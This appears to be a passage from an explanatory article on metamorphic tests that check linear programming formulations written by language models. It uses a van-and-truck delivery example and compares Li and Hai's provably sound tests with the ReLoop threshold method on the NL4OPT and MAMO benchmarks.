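The first of these tests makes an activity prohibitively expensive. Vans are worth using only while a trip costs less than $12, because trucks deliver packages for $1.50 each. Finding such break-even points is a standard part of sensitivity analysis, the study of how optimal plans respond to changes in the data. In an example from the University of Washington's *Lecture 13*, one type of computer chip is not worth making unless the profit on a batch rises from $2,000 to $3,500. Beyond the break-even point, a high price has the same effect as a ban. The best plan uses ten truck trips and costs $300 whether a van trip costs a million dollars or the tester sets the number of van trips to zero. A formulation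 that omits the vans' cost from the objective fails this test. It treats vans as free, so its optimum is $0 at any van price but $300 when vans are banned.

Another test sets all requirements to zero. If the objective contains only costs and nothing else forces any activity, the best plan is to do nothing, at zero cost.

The exchange test swaps all the numbers between two activities that play the same role in the problem. If trucks now cost $10 and carry 8 packages, and vans cost $30 and carry 20, only the names have changed, so the lowest cost must still be $250.

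### A reversed constraint that costs nothing

Suppose the language model reverses the first constraint of the original example and writes 8v ≤ 200. The cheapest plan is then to make no trips, at a cost of $0. If the tester raises the requirement from 200 to 240, the correct cost rises from $250 to $300, but the reversed formulation still gives $0. The direction test does not expose the error because it checks only that the cost does not fall.

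Raising the requirement to 1,000 does expose the reversed formulation. The correct one becomes infeasible because it would take 125 trips, but the reversed one still has a solution. Li and Hai call this a crush test. Another way to run one is to set a capacity to zero.

To use this test, the tester must know that the correct formulation is infeasible at 1,000, which Li and Hai establish by solving a trusted formulation with the same change. Such a formulation is a test oracle, which a company with a new problem would not have. Li and Hai therefore skip the crush test in what they call deployment mode, where the tester has only the roles and the language model's formulation. The reversed formulation then passes every other test, because its cost is 0 whichever numbers the tester tries. A person would notice that delivering 200 packages cannot be free, but if only one of fifty constraints were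 reversed, the total cost might look plausible.

### The soundness theorem

Li and Hai prove that a faithful formulation passes every test whose preconditions hold. They prove this one test at a time, using arguments like those above. A failed test therefore shows that the formulation contradicts the roles, and it identifies the number and the response that were wrong. In deployment mode, the theorem covers every test except the crush test.

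The definition of faithfulness excludes some correct formulations, such as those in which a number must appear in two constraints. For example, the 8 packages per trip might also count towards a storage limit at the destination. The theorem does not cover these cases.

It also assumes exact arithmetic, and a program must use a specific number for the "prohibitive" price. Li and Hai solve the formulation at two very high prices and check whether the optimum has stopped changing. In a constructed example where the only alternative was ten billion times as expensive, this test rejected correct formulations until Li and Hai chose higher prices.

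### Why thresholds cause false alarms

Lian and colleagues had already tested formulations by changing their numbers, but with a less precise rule. Their system, ReLoop, multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100 and solves again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, the system treats the constraint as missing and prompts the language model to repair the formulation. It records changes between 5% and 30% as uncertain. A larger change, or an infeasible result, counts as a pass.

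Correct formulations fail this test if a limit is far higher than the solution needs. Suppose the road in the delivery example can take at most 50,000 vans. A thousandth of that is 50, still more than the 25 trips needed, so the cost stays at $250 and ReLoop reports the limit as missing. Li and Hai prove that no threshold solves this problem. For any threshold above zero, there are correct formulations that the tester always flags, and with a threshold of zero it never flags anything.

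ReLoop limits the harm from false alarms by undoing any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%, but this also undoes correct repairs with larger effects. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark of 203 problems, the threshold tests and repairs still raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 75.4% to 79.8%. They corrected 11 formulations and broke two.

### Results on known errors

Li and Hai took 326 reference formulations from NL4OPT, a collection of short word problems, and made 6,947 faulty versions of them, each with one error. They ran their own tests and a reimplementation of ReLoop's threshold rule, without ReLoop's repair step. The table shows how many formulations each method flagged.

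| Error | Li and Hai, with a trusted formulation | Li and Hai, without one | Threshold tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Minimizing instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Cost or reward missing | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
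| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Constraint added that never matters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The theorem predicts no false alarms, so the first row mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The threshold tester flagged more of the errors, but it also flagged over half of the correct formulations. It flagged reversed objectives only slightly more often than correct ones (56.4% compared with 54.9%). It was more informative about missing constraints, which it was designed to find.

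Li and Hai treat the five errors from the reversed objective to the missing constraint as core, and their tests detected 56.1% of them. But this figure includes detections by the crush test and other checks that use the trusted formulation. The table's third column implies that the tests would have detected only about 29% without a trusted formulation.

They also report that the tests detected 70.0% of errors with certified preconditions, meaning errors for which they had confirmed the conditions under which a suitable test should work. For a missing constraint, the condition is that the trusted formulation becomes infeasible when the tester changes that constraint's number. The 70.0% covers a different set of errors from the 56.1%: missing constraints, missing costs or rewards, rates attached to the wrong activity, and two kinds of fixed numbers that do not change when the data do. The tests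 caught all 270 missing constraints with certified preconditions. Across the same kinds of error, they detected 23.5% of those where the preconditions did not hold.

Of the 5,545 faulty formulations whose errors are detectable according to the theory, 1,321 had the same optimal value as the correct formulation, so checking that value against an answer key would have missed them. Li and Hai's tests flagged 40.4% of them, again with the trusted formulation available.

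Testing a formulation takes about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds. Zadorojniy and colleagues instead had a language model write the tests, which gives no guarantee against false alarms. On nine formulations from a separate run, their tests rejected both wrong ones but also two of the seven correct ones.

### What the tests cannot detect

Li and Hai prove that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors, such as a rescaled objective. If the language model writes 20v instead of 10v, every cost doubles, but comparisons between costs stay the same and zero remains zero. Li and Hai call this error harmless because the best plan is still 25 trips, but it could mislead a company that uses the reported cost of $500 to set its budget.

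The tests also miss an extra constraint that never binds, meaning that it does not restrict the solution at any value the tester tries. In the delivery example, an invented limit of a million trips makes no difference, but it would if the company later had to deliver ten million packages.

Unit errors can pass every test that changes one number at a time. For example, a formulation that always multiplies the price of a van trip by ten behaves exactly like a correct formulation for a company with more expensive vans. Exchange tests can expose the error if the problem contains an interchangeable activity. In the earlier example with trucks, the faulty formulation prices a van trip at $100, so its solution uses trucks and costs $300. After the swap, trucks have the cheaper price of $10 for 8 packages, and the total cost falls to $250 when it should stay the same. Li and Hai detected 38.8% of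 unit errors, almost all of them through exchange tests.

Without a trusted formulation, the tests also miss every deleted constraint, since the remaining formulation is consistent with itself. In actual use, Li and Hai's software rejects a formulation that omits any listed number other than a percentage. That should catch many omissions before the tests begin, but not a missing constraint that contains no number from the text. In one of their examples, a bakery chain must decide which depots to open, and a constraint prevents closed depots from shipping. Deleting this constraint for one depot lowered the optimal cost from $2,760 to $2,150, but no test failed, so only someone who knew the correct cost could have noticed the error.

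To find errors like these, the tester must compare the formulation with the text again. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar et al., 2026) uses the solver to create small questions that a language model can answer from the problem description. In one example, a formulation wrongly divides a storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so it allows an inventory of 20 but not 21. The language model can easily answer from the description that 21 is allowed. This catches a unit error without an interchangeable activity, but the verdict is only as reliable as the language model.

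Li and Hai showed a similar trade-off by asking DeepSeek-V4-flash to judge whole formulations, with a majority vote over five answers. It recognized 93.2% of 132 faulty formulations but rejected 11.7% of 60 correct ones, mostly because it wrongly required whole numbers. Their own tests detected 47.7% of the faulty formulations. They suggest acting on failed tests first and treating the language model's other objections as advice.

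### When the roles are wrong

In practice a language model also has to extract the roles from the text, and its mistakes bring back false alarms. Suppose it labels the van's capacity of 8 packages per trip as a requirement. The tester expects that raising the 8 to 10 will not lower the cost. In the correct formulation the cost falls from $250 to $200, because fuller vans make fewer trips, so the test fails. The theorem still holds, since the formulation does contradict the stated role, but the error is in the model's label and not in the formulation.

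Li and Hai had an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, extract the roles and write eight formulations for each NL4OPT problem. Their tests flagged 155 of the 562 formulations with the right optimal value (27.6%). They examined all 155 with the help of a language model, and people checked some of its verdicts:

| Finding | Formulations |
|---|---|
| The failed test exposed a real error | 5 |
| The role was wrong, but the formulation had another error | 31 |
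| The role was wrong and the formulation was correct | 119 |

The model confused rates with requirements or capacities, and it listed some costs in the objective when they belonged in a budget constraint. It also gave some activities more detailed labels than the formulation's variables, which disrupted the exchange tests.

As a remedy, Li and Hai added a check that each number appears in the kind of place its role implies. A requirement, for example, should be on the right-hand side of a constraint. If the 8 is labelled as a requirement but multiplies v, the tester skips the direction and curvature tests for that number. The check reduced the number of formulations with the right optimum that were flagged from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of formulations with a wrong optimum that the tests found from 27.6% to 15.9%.

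The tests did not clearly help to choose among the eight formulations either. A majority vote selected one with the right optimum for 39.3% of the NL4OPT problems. Discarding flagged formulations before the vote lowered this to 36.4%, or raised it to 41.0% with the additional check, but neither change was statistically significant. Frequent false alarms can lower the success rate substantially. On MAMO EasyLP, a larger set of problems, discarding every formulation the threshold tester flagged reduced it from 43.6% to 29.8%.

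A wrong role can also hide an error. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's failures may be correlated when it both extracts the constraints and writes the formulation. If it reads "at least 200" as "at most 200" both times, it will label the number as a capacity and write 8v ≤ 200. The formulation is faithful to the assigned roles, so the soundness theorem guarantees it will pass.
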